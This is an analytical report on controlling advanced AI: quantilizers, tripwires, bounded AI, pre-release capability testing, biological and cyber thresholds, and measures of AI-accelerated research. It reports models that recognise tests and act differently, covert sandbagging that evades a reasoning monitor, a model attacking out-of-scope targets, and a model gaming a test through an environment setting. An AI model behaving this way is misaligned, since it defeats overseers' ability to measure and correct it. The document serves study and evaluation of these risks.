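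Stunting means deliberately restricting the system's intellectual abilities or its access to information, for instance by running it on slow hardware or keeping certain subjects out of its data. Bostrom saw that the right amount is hard to find, because a system stunted too little can still improve itself out of control, while one stunted too much isn't useful. There may be little or no room between the two, since the skills that make a system a useful programmer are largely the ones it would need to work on its own code.

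A tripwire is an automatic check that shuts the system down when it detects signs of danger. It can monitor behaviour, such as an attempt to reach a forbidden network, or ability, such as a sudden jump in test scores. Yudkowsky's counter monitors ability. A more able system is more likely to find the tripwire and avoid it, so an ability tripwire has to trigger well below the level its designers fear.

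*Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's chapter, objects that methods like stunting seem only to stall a superintelligence. Someone less careful may then build an unconstrained AI that overtakes the controlled one. The notes compare this to slowing AI research, which helps in the short term while people look for better solutions. This is a fair criticism of stunting as a full solution to the control problem, but it applies much less here, because the purpose of "not yet" is to delay.

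### Satisficing

Another approach changes how hard the system pursues its goal without changing its ability. A maximiser chooses the action with the highest expected utility, where utility measures how good an outcome is by the system's own standard. A satisficer (the term comes from the economist Herbert Simon) accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a set level.

A satisficer may behave modestly, but its definition doesn't guarantee that. A trading system that needs to earn $1 million might do so by investing cautiously, or through a scheme that earns $50 million and crashes the stock market. Both meet the target, and the rule gives no reason to prefer the cautious one. The system might also meet its target by building a maximiser and letting that do the trading.

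### Quantilizers and their cost bound

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a more precise version. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people already trust, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by likelihood. It sorts them by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction *q*. With *q* = 1 it imitates the human exactly, and as *q* approaches zero it becomes a maximiser over the actions the human might take.

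The purpose is to limit harm that the utility function leaves out. Let γ(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the trusted distribution, and let *c*(*a*) be its hidden cost, which is never negative. The quantilizer keeps only the best actions, whose probabilities under γ add up to *q*. (An action on the boundary counts in part.) To make the probabilities add up to one again, it divides them by *q*. The probability that it takes any given action, Q(*a*), is therefore at most γ(*a*)/*q*. Multiplying by the costs and adding over all actions gives

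Σ Q(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ γ(*a*)*c*(*a*).

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution, or 100 times for *q* = 0.01. Suppose a human trader has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing a trade that does $1 billion of hidden damage, which makes the expected damage $1,000. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has a chance of at most one in 10,000 of choosing that trade, so its expected damage is at most $100,000. A maximiser that ranked the trade first would choose it every time.

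MIRI reports that no other strategy with the same guarantee on harm does better. But the guarantee depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If ordinary human behaviour already carries a small risk of catastrophe, the quantilizer may multiply that risk by 100. The derivation also fails if hidden effects can be beneficial as well as harmful, because large benefits in the trusted distribution could offset large harms and make its average harm look small.

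A simple way to get a similar bound is to generate 100 candidate answers from a trusted model and use the one that scores best. The chance that a particular answer appears among 100 draws is at most 100 times its chance in a single draw, so the factor is again 100. Finding a model to trust is difficult because reinforcement learning moves a model away from the human writing it first learned from. *Quantilization*, a reference entry on the idea, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

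The bound has several gaps as a way to stop a system getting too smart. It does not limit ability, because the formula includes no measure of ability. The quantilizer may predict the consequences of its actions with superhuman accuracy, and *q* limits only how selectively it uses those predictions.

The factor of 100 also doesn't cover repeated use. Consider a harmful plan with three steps, each of which a human takes 1% of the time, independently of the others. The human completes the plan once in a million attempts. If each step ranks in the top 1% of options at that point, a quantilizer that chooses step by step completes the plan every time, so the factor grows from 100 to 100³. Applying the method once to whole plans would bring the factor back to 100, but people would then need a trusted distribution over whole plans. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated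 games.

MIRI thinks a quantilizer can sometimes avoid the problem of a limited system building other agents. If handing a decision to a maximiser would be bizarre under the trusted distribution, the quantilizer will rarely do it. This works for a trading system, but much less well for a system that imitates AI researchers, because training more capable models is part of their job. If the researchers start such a training run in 1% of comparable decisions, and starting one ranks highest among the options, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 starts one every time.

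A poor choice of distribution can remove the protection altogether. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) covers quantilizers that start by treating every option as equally likely. Suppose ten outcomes are possible, and nine require the agent to stay switched on. If someone assigns the quantilizer's preferences at random, it picks one of those nine 90% of the time, whatever the value of *q*. A quantilizer's safety therefore comes mostly from the human behaviour it starts from.

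### Bounded AI

Supporters of "bounded AI" would limit which abilities a system has, rather than how capable it is overall. They hope a system can be good enough in one field to provide much of what people want from superintelligence, but too weak elsewhere to cause a catastrophe. Their main example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It is extremely useful to biologists but cannot run a company or deceive its operators. Supporters also want assurance that people can interrupt the system in time, and they want stronger assurance when its limits are less certain.

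One argument for such a region is that models were uneven in early 2025. A system might answer doctoral-level science questions but fail to play noughts and crosses perfectly. Supporters concede that this unevenness may disappear as models improve, in which case developers would have to create it on purpose, for example by leaving politics and psychology out of the training data of a system for drug research. Supporters would apply the bound to the model and its harness together.

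One critic replied that developers wouldn't stop at bounded systems just because those had proved valuable. Convincing the leading companies wouldn't be enough, since many others will eventually be able to build something more powerful. The critic thought a bounded system is worth building mainly if it can do something decisive to prevent this. The proposal's defenders answered that the risks people will accept depend partly on what is already available, so good bounded systems might reduce the demand for general ones.

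An older objection comes from debates over "tool AI", which would only answer questions and leave all action to people. Acting independently is often useful for reaching a goal, so a sufficiently able tool has reason to become more like an agent. Supporters of bounded AI say that restricting a system to a narrow field reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. They also exclude fields where large harms are possible and people understand little, including the automation of AI safety research, apart from subtasks that people can check. AI research in general would be hard to defend as safer by the same standard, so the proposal helps little with the systems that worry people most.

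### Clauses in model-behaviour documents

AI companies already publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and they train the models to follow them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026 version) and OpenAI's Model Spec (late 2025 versions) both contain rules about power, oversight and training, but neither contains a rule that the model should stay below a certain level of ability.

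| What the company asks of the model | What an observer could check |
|---|---|
| Do not undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut down the model (Anthropic) | Whether a shutdown or retraining order works, in the situations that testers try |
| Do not influence the training of any model, including itself, in ways that the people in charge forbid or would forbid if asked (Anthropic) | Breaches of explicit bans, if the company logs changes to training data, code and grades; what people would have forbidden is a matter of judgement |
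| Do not accumulate computing power, data or credentials as an end in itself (OpenAI) | The accumulation, from account records, but not the motive |
| Work within an agreed scope, and stop at a set time or condition unless someone renews it (OpenAI) | Whether work stopped on time, from a clock and an activity log |
| Behave the same way whether or not anyone is watching (Anthropic) | Only indirectly, by comparing announced tests with covert monitoring |

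The OpenAI clause on scope is the easiest to check because two observers with the same log would nearly always agree on whether the system had complied. The clause on accumulating resources is harder to apply because it depends on the agent's purpose. An agent that rents extra servers to finish a large job may be doing what the user wanted, but it would break the rule if it wanted the servers for their own sake. A fixed spending limit would be cruder but easier to enforce, since that only requires checking what the agent spent.

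Anthropic's clause on training comes closest to limiting self-improvement, but it restricts unauthorised influence instead. When the company asks Claude to work on a later model, Claude is meant to follow the company's intentions rather than its own views about how that model should turn out, and to keep the work easy for people to understand. A model that followed this clause perfectly would still help build a far more capable successor if asked.

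## Testing for dangerous capabilities before release

A developer that cannot count on a model to restrain itself can test the model for dangerous capabilities and hold back its release if it scores too high. The largest AI companies already do this under their safety frameworks, so outsiders can examine how this works in practice.

### From a harm scenario to a decision

A release gate has eight steps, shown here for a ransomware attack.

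1. The developer describes a specific harm. In this case, a criminal group with moderate skills breaks into a company's network, locks its files and demands payment.
2. The developer works out which ability would make that harm more likely. Here it is the ability to carry out a long attack with little human help, from the first break-in to control of the whole network.
3. The developer sets a threshold. OpenAI's "High" level for cybersecurity includes models that automate complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets", meaning systems with decent defences.
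4. Testers choose proxy tasks, such as a simulated corporate network, because they can't let a model attack real companies.
5. Testers try to bring out the model's full ability, often by using a version that the developer hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests.
6. Testers reach a verdict. They rule the ability in, rule it out, or report that they cannot rule it out.
7. Unless they have ruled it out, the developer adds safeguards, such as monitoring and checks on who may use the model, and tests those as well.
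8. Someone decides whether to release the model, to whom, and with which features.

Companies differ most at the third step. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) compares the cyber thresholds of three companies. Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model adds expected harm "at severe scale", while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026. Two months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached the High cyber level and triggered extra safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the same simulated attack, but Anthropic no longer had a cyber threshold for it to cross.

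When developers cannot rule out a dangerous ability, they usually treat the model as if it has it. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that the company could not rule out the model helping people acquire biological weapons, and released it under stronger safeguards. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 reached its High level for biology, but treated the model as High. This default is sensible, since a developer's ignorance shouldn't count in favour of release, but it makes the verdict depend on how much evidence a company requires before it rules an ability out.

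### What a full evaluation would have to cover

Testing a model "fully" would mean covering every relevant combination of domain, model version, tools, later training and release condition.

The main companies track three domains: cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research. But testers can look only for dangers they have thought of. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a language model also trained on genetic data, which might spot biological threats that people have missed.

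A developer also has several versions of a model, including checkpoints (copies saved during training), a "helpful-only" version that doesn't refuse requests, and smaller related models. Each can use different tools, and test scores vary with the harness (the software that runs the model during a test). Customers may fine-tune the model after release, as may anyone who steals it. How the model is released also matters, because anyone can download and alter a model with open weights, whereas a company can monitor a model that people use through its servers.

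Three domains, four versions, three sets of tools, and five release conditions, each tested with and without further fine-tuning, make 360 combinations to test. The list grows after release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. By the end of that month, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had new appendices on two related models and on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

Developers can reduce the work by testing the most dangerous combination, which is the helpful-only version with the best tools. If that version cannot do something, weaker versions probably can't either. Anthropic used a related argument for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) describes the model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. But a model that is weaker overall may still be stronger in one dangerous field, so testers have to check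 those fields separately.

### How many attempts a verdict needs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether frontier models can carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a newer checkpoint did so in 6 of 10 in May.

With so few attempts, the true success rate remains very uncertain. The earlier calculation for a run of trials without a violation also works for a run of *n* failures. At 95% confidence, the highest success rate that is still compatible with complete failure is

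*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If a model fails every attempt, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate is about 26% for 10 attempts and 3% for 100. A model that failed all ten attempts could therefore still succeed about one time in four. The table uses the same standard for models tested on the network, with a separate 95% bound in each direction.

| Model | Complete attacks | Lowest compatible rate | Highest compatible rate |
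|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 of 15 | 0% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 4% | 51% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 9% | 61% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May | 6 of 10 | 30% | 85% |

Anterola and colleagues list the success rates of the two Opus models as below 5%, but these results can't show that. Establishing a rate below 5% would take 59 failures in a row, and establishing one below 1% would take 299. The improvement in Mythos Preview is also uncertain. If two equally able versions had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, their totals would differ by at least three about 37% of the time.

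Testers could use these bounds to define the three verdicts. Suppose the developer chooses 5% as the success rate that matters. Testers would rule the ability in if the lower bound is above 5%, rule it out if the upper bound is below 5%, and otherwise report "cannot rule out". They would then rule the ability in for both versions of Mythos Preview and report "cannot rule out" for the other three models.

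Anterola and colleagues propose a different minimum threshold. A model would need enhanced safeguards once the lower confidence bound on its completion rate exceeded zero, with a fixed harness and 100 million tokens per attempt. They chose a confidence bound so that the verdict wouldn't depend on one lucky attempt, but the Clopper–Pearson method they specify gives a lower bound above zero after any success, so a single completion is enough. A model with a true rate of 5% would cross the threshold in about 40% of ten-attempt tests. Its developer would also have a reason to prefer fewer attempts, so it matters that the proposal fixes the number in advance.

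More attempts reduce uncertainty only about the model's performance on this network. A model could succeed there every time because its training covered the software, then fail on a network built differently. Testers who can run 100 attempts would probably learn more by spreading them across ten networks than by running them all on one.

### Expected harm as a common measure

A success rate on a simulated network doesn't tell a government how much damage a release would do. Anterola and colleagues therefore suggest converting misuse thresholds into expected harm, which would also make differently worded thresholds comparable. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year (*N*) by the chance of success (*P*) and the average harm per success (*h*). They do this with and without the AI model, take the difference, and add up the results:

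Δ*H* = Σ (*N*₁*P*₁*h*₁ − *N*₀*P*₀*h*₀),

where 1 stands for a world with the model and 0 for the baseline without it. Finally, they multiply by a factor *s* for the release condition, which equals 1 when the public can use the model through an API (a connection to the company's servers).

For ransomware attacks on large companies, the paper assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI. Half of these succeed and cost $4 million each, for a baseline harm of $100 billion a year. The paper also assumes that a model at Mythos Preview's level would add 10% more attempts, or 5,000, and that 60% of these would succeed, as on AISI's network. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year. This figure excludes the baseline harm because it counts only the added attempts.

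Repeating this for ten types of attack gives a total of $67.9 billion a year. The release condition changes it greatly:

| Release condition | Factor *s* | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public API with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| API for approved users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Use inside the company | Near 0 | Below $0.01 billion |

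The factors vary by type of attacker. Identity checks exclude most petty criminals, for example, but a state's agents can pose as a legitimate business.

The paper compares these totals with $1 billion, the damage figure in California's SB 53. To bring the damage below that figure, safeguards would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of what a public API allows (1 ÷ 67.9). This is probably the most useful result, because it gives auditors something to measure, such as how often impostors pass the identity checks or users get around the model's refusals.

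The dollar figures are much weaker. The release factors are the authors' own unsourced estimates. The authors also adjusted the baseline for each type of attack to make the total match an outside estimate of $500 billion a year, which has a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Even at the bottom of that range, a public API would add $13.6 billion. The reference figure from SB 53 isn't quite comparable either, since it applies to a single incident, while the model adds up a year of mostly small crimes.

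A more serious problem is that the total hardly depends on the test. About $50 billion of it comes from common crimes such as phishing and email fraud. A model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion, according to the paper, so it would also exceed a limit of $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues don't base their proposed threshold on the dollar calculation, so this problem weakens the threshold itself less than the idea of expressing it as expected harm.

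The total changes under other assumptions. If existing attackers also used the model and reached a 60% success rate, ransomware against large companies would add $32 billion rather than $12 billion. If AI helped defenders prevent three-quarters of the added harm from common crimes, $30.7 billion would remain.

### Why biology has no number

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological attacks, with harm measured in casualties, but they don't supply values for it. For cybercrime, researchers can check assumptions against breach reports and known incidents. The base rate of sophisticated biological attacks in modern times is effectively zero, so nobody has observed how often they succeed or how much harm a typical one does. Experts can estimate both, but they have no outcomes to check their estimates against.

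The paper divides an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiplies the chances of success at each. Where attackers have alternative routes through a stage, only one has to work, so two independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 19% chance of getting through that stage.

AI tests mostly cover the early stages of an attack, which depend on information. The later stages depend more on equipment and practical laboratory skills, and there are no generally accepted AI tests for them. If a model raised the chance of successful planning from 50% to 100%, it would double the chance that the whole attack succeeds. But if that chance were one in a million, it would rise only to two in a million, and further improvement in planning would add nothing. The authors warn that this reassurance may not last, because laboratory automation and AI design tools are beginning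 to lower the practical barriers.

There is little direct evidence of how much models help. In a controlled study by the research organisation RAND in 2024, teams with a language model produced attack plans that were not significantly more viable than those of teams with only the internet. In Anthropic's trials, people working on laboratory protocols scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without a model, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just short of the warning level of 2.0 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the results came without confidence intervals, so the rise and the fall may both be due to chance.

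The authors therefore specify only how a future threshold could be set. Experts would estimate how much AI helps at the hardest stages, and a simulation would combine their estimates and uncertainties. Nobody has yet produced suitable estimates. The authors seem right not to give a number, since a precise figure would look as well supported as the cyber estimate but rest on much less evidence. For automated AI research, they measure the pace of progress instead of expected harm.

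### GPT-6 Astra at OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as Critical, its highest level, if the model can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

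On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. By 1 September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached this level.

ExploitBench, one of the automated tests, measures whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, a program that runs JavaScript in web browsers, into working attacks. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI suspects the score is too high because the model may have seen some of these flaws in training. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one and exploited that instead.

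To check this, OpenAI assembled 20 V8 flaws that had become public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered two zero-days. In another internal test, Astra broke through 10 of 22 targets modelled on OpenAI's own systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke through one. Astra scored only 42.4% on ExploitGym, a harder test that requires complete attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

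The definition of Critical doesn't include a score on any of these tests, and the expert-led assessments test more directly whether a model meets it. OpenAI reports that in those assessments, Astra built an attack that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. Astra also combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

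This is strong evidence of ability, because an attack either works or it doesn't, and a model can't make one work by guessing what the testers want. It is weaker evidence that Astra meets the exact wording, because the public examples concern a browser and an operating system. A second assessor could reasonably ask whether that amounts to "many" critical systems, but OpenAI took the more cautious reading.

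OpenAI released Astra despite the Critical verdict after concluding, as required, that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company trained Astra to refuse more cyber requests, added monitoring that can stop a task, and at first limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. In a test with prompts designed to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's other safeguards should stop some of the remaining 8.5%. But nobody can tell from a refusal rate whether exposure has fallen close to the 1.5% in the expected-harm calculation, because the two figures measure different things. Once testers find that a model has a dangerous ability, the release decision depends mainly on the evidence for the safeguards, and OpenAI judged that evidence itself.

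### Claude Opus 5.5 and Anthropic's biological thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help more capable groups, such as moderately funded teams with expert support, cause damage far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5, which it launched in September 2026, reaches CB-1 but not CB-2.

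Anthropic had reached the same pair of verdicts on Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview in April. It first reached the positive verdict in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, when it declared CB-1 crossed as a precaution. It had tested that model with trials of how much it helped people acquire weapons, attempts by experts to misuse it, virology questions, and tasks on evading the screening of DNA orders.

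CB-2 is harder to judge. For Mythos Preview, the supporting evidence included a trial in which assessors found no plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. The wording of CB-2 is also a problem. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic accepted in the Opus 4.7 card that CB-2, taken "at face value", already covers that model and many others, since they give significant help to such groups. Anthropic considered this reading too literal and not the risk its policy was about. It also found it hard to be confident whether any model passes CB-1, and said it would probably revise the wording.

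Two assessors with the same test results could therefore reach opposite conclusions about CB-2, depending on whether they followed the threshold's wording or its purpose. Anthropic may well be right about the purpose, but it interpreted its own threshold after seeing the results.

According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, the safety framework Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on using thresholds to rule capabilities in or out and more on assessing overall risk. An overall assessment can include evidence that a threshold would ignore, but it is harder for others to repeat.

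OpenAI took a more numerical approach to Astra's biological abilities, which it rated High but not Critical. It used four tests for the Critical level, and Astra scored below the threshold on all of them. In one, which involves predicting whether altered viral shells will assemble properly, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. An outsider could check such a result, but its significance is less clear because the tests use harmless stand-ins, such as viruses that infect bacteria, and OpenAI describes several of the thresholds as difficult to set. It based three of the thresholds partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

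### Why a failed test proves little

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper one, because a model that fails a task might have succeeded with better tools or more time. In their clearest example, from 2024, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate at exploiting a certain kind of software flaw rose from 5% to 71% after researchers gave it a better harness.

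Tests can still understate what newer models can do. On AISI's simulated network, performance improved by up to 59% when models received 100 million tokens instead of 10 million, and it showed no sign of levelling off. OpenAI likewise describes its results for Astra as a lower bound.

How testers score refusals can change whether a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge relevant to biological threats, with a threshold of 80% based on experts' answers. Astra got 38 right and refused or avoided about 16. If testers count the refusals as wrong, Astra scores 63%, which is below the threshold. It scores above the threshold if they count the refusals as correct, as OpenAI does to be cautious (90%), or leave them out (38 out of 44, or 86%).

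For misuse, testers only have to find more than attackers will, not everything a model could do. They have advantages over attackers, such as access to helpful-only versions and the ability to fine-tune the model for the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle, but they think current tests fall well short of it. Testers lose these advantages if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, since attackers can then make the same modifications and have much longer to work on them. The advantages also don't help when the concern is a model acting on its own, because that model might use abilities that no person has discovered.

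### Models that recognise tests

Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs of this awareness in Astra's written reasoning in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5 showed it in 27.7% of samples at the lower of those settings. Given Astra's awareness and a testing period of only three days, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's real tendencies.

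One response is to make tests resemble ordinary work. OpenAI replayed 54,218 real internal coding tasks with simulated tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, much less often than in Apollo's tests. When OpenAI excluded all tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so openly expressed awareness doesn't explain the improvement.

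That check cannot rule out that the model knows it is being tested but doesn't write this down. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic as saying that this model can often tell tests from real use without mentioning the difference. He agrees with the company that this isn't yet affecting the results much, but expects later models to recognise tests more often and comment on it less.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly prohibited using it. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, so it may have attacked partly because it took the targets to be simulated too. AISI doesn't know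 how much this influenced Astra and is running further experiments.

### Models that underperform on purpose

Whether a model knows it is being tested matters less when measuring ability, unless the model deliberately does badly, which is known as sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A drop that large could easily take a model from above a threshold to below it.

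OpenAI also checked whether a second AI system could catch the deception by reading Astra's reasoning. When Astra was told to avoid detection, this monitor caught it on fewer than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong. The same monitor caught GPT-5.6 Sol almost every time. On a programming test, it never caught Astra. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch the model if it tried to sandbag covertly.

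Astra did this because OpenAI told it to, so the experiment doesn't show that it would do so unprompted. Testers can also fine-tune a model on the dangerous task, which may bring out an ability it is hiding. Barnett and Thiergart think this could work where people have good examples to train on, such as known software flaws, but not for superhuman abilities, because no one can supply the examples.

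Sandbagging can only lower a score, so it doesn't cast doubt on the verdict that Astra is Critical in cyber, which rests on attacks that worked. But the verdict that Astra is below Critical in biology rests on low scores, which could come from inability, poor elicitation or sandbagging. A developer therefore needs much more evidence to rule out an ability than to show that a model has it.

### Tests that become too easy

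Once most new models score close to the maximum on a test, it can no longer show which is more capable. Frontier models now score about 93% on Cybench, a popular set of hacking challenges. OpenAI has retired two of the tests it used for its High cyber level for the same reason and is considering retiring two of its biological tests.

Developers can replace old tests with harder or more recent ones, as OpenAI did with its 20 new browser flaws. But then results are no longer comparable over time, and the developer has to choose a new threshold at about the same time as it learns how its latest model performs. Anterola and colleagues would have every company use the same test, harness and number of attempts, which would make results comparable but also give every developer the same known target to train for.

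New tests can have faults that take a while to appear. In one of the biological tests that OpenAI retired, the model had to choose among five proteins designed to attach to a target, without being told how many actually did. Some versions of the model inferred that only one did from the name of a setting in the test environment, which contained "single_true".

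## Thresholds for AI systems that do AI research

Testers can check whether a cyberattack worked, but there is no comparable event to check for automated AI research, the third danger that the main companies track. The fear is that AI will speed up its own development, so the companies' thresholds mostly concern the pace of progress. Measuring that pace requires comparing models over time, which no test of a single model can do.

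### What the three frameworks require

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if its effect is comparable to giving each OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it meets either of two indicators. The leading indicator is being "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is causing a "generational" improvement, such as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (four weeks, for example), and sustaining that pace "for several months".

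At the Critical level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet its Critical standard. Fortune (2026) describes this as a pledge to pause until the company has worked out better controls. Under the literal wording, though, OpenAI could resume development once it had described adequate safeguards, before it had built them.

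Anthropic's threshold has two conditions in the April 2026 version of its policy, which Anterola and colleagues reproduce. The company must see, or expect to see, overall capabilities progressing twice as fast as it would expect without significant AI contributions to research. It must also be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for much of the doubling, rather than, say, extra staff or computing power.

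Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years' normal progress in one. Suppose a normal year brings three times as much computation and methods that use it three times as efficiently, a ninefold increase in effective scale. A year at double the pace would then bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Doubling the rate of progress is a much higher standard than doubling researchers' productivity, because productivity is only one input, and doubling it doesn't necessarily double the rate.

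Google DeepMind's September 2025 threshold covers a model that people have used to accelerate AI development, resulting in "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates." It does not quantify the acceleration.

All three companies judge for themselves whether they have crossed their thresholds. Anthropic has also let METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, review the conclusions about automated research in its risk reports.

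| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Time taken by one generation of improvement, or whether an agent is a superhuman researcher | Rate of progress in overall capabilities | Rate of AI progress |
| Baseline | Progress in 2024 | The rate expected without significant AI contributions | "Historical rates", with no dates |
| Threshold | Five times as fast, for several months | Twice as fast, observed or expected | "Substantially" faster |
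| Part played by AI | The model causes the improvement | Automation plausibly explains much of the doubling | The model's use produces the acceleration |
| Decider | OpenAI | Anthropic, with outside review by METR | Google DeepMind |
| Action | Halt development until safeguards are specified | The threshold's wording names none; METR calls it an early warning | Stronger protection against theft of the model |

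The baselines differ more than they may appear to in the table. OpenAI compares its pace with that of a past year, which it can in principle look up. Anthropic compares its pace with what it would be now without AI's help, which nobody can observe. But the words "or expect" allow Anthropic to act on a forecast, while OpenAI's lagging indicator is met only after months of very fast progress.

### Five times the usual pace for three months

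Anterola and colleagues combine these texts into one minimum rule that they think all three companies have implicitly accepted. A model crosses the threshold if it makes AI progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months.

The paper uses these numbers because they make OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds equivalent in one respect. Suppose normal progress is one unit a year. A year at twice the pace brings two units, one more than usual. Three months at five times the pace bring 1.25 units instead of 0.25, also one more than usual. The paper adopts the fivefold threshold because reaching it takes more advanced AI, so a company with an earlier trigger should be able to accept it too. The equivalence depends on reading OpenAI's "several months" as three. If the phrase means six months, OpenAI's threshold allows two extra units.

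To measure progress, the paper proposes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. The index combines results from many tests of varying difficulty into one score. Developers can therefore compare models released years apart, and the index remains useful as long as some of its tests are still hard. If *C*ₙ is the score of a company's latest leading model and *t*ₙ is its release date, the rate of improvement since the model *k* places earlier is

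*r* = (*C*ₙ − *C*ₙ₋ₖ) / (*t*ₙ − *t*ₙ₋ₖ).

The company has crossed the threshold if *r* is at least five times the baseline rate *r*₀ and the two releases are at least three months apart. Only models that beat all the company's earlier ones count. If a company releases models more often than every three months, assessors use the most recent earlier model that is at least three months older than the new one.

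Epoch puts recent progress at the frontier at about 15 points a year, or 3.75 points a quarter. To sustain five times that rate for three months, a developer would have to gain about 19 points. That is more than the 17 points OpenAI gained in the 13 months between GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167 in September 2026.

A developer progressing at twice the usual rate would gain 7.5 points in a quarter or 30 in a year. OpenAI's released models gained 17 points in 13 months, or about 16 a year, so they show almost no acceleration by either standard.

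The twofold threshold would give an earlier warning, but a doubling is harder to detect over a short period. Suppose each score could independently be wrong by two points in either direction. The difference between two scores is then uncertain by about 2.8 points. Over three months, that error equals 0.75 times the normal pace, which could easily hide a doubling or falsely suggest one, but not a fivefold increase. Over a year, the error falls to about 0.19 times the normal pace. A company that wants to detect a doubling reliably may therefore have to wait most of a year while the doubled pace continues.

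### How the baseline and the period change the verdict

In the paper's own example, the baseline comes from just two models. Claude 3 Opus scored 122 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released 357 days later, scored 138, which gives 16.36 points a year. The arithmetic is right, but Anterola and colleagues took the scores from a PDF of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview and warn that they are imprecise. An error of one point in each score, in opposite directions, would move the baseline to anywhere between about 14.3 and 18.4. Anthropic's own line through eight models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6, rises by about 13.6 points a year. Five times the baseline for three months would be 20 points on the paper's figure and 17 on Anthropic's. (Anthropic uses its own selection of tests, so its scores aren't comparable with Epoch's.)

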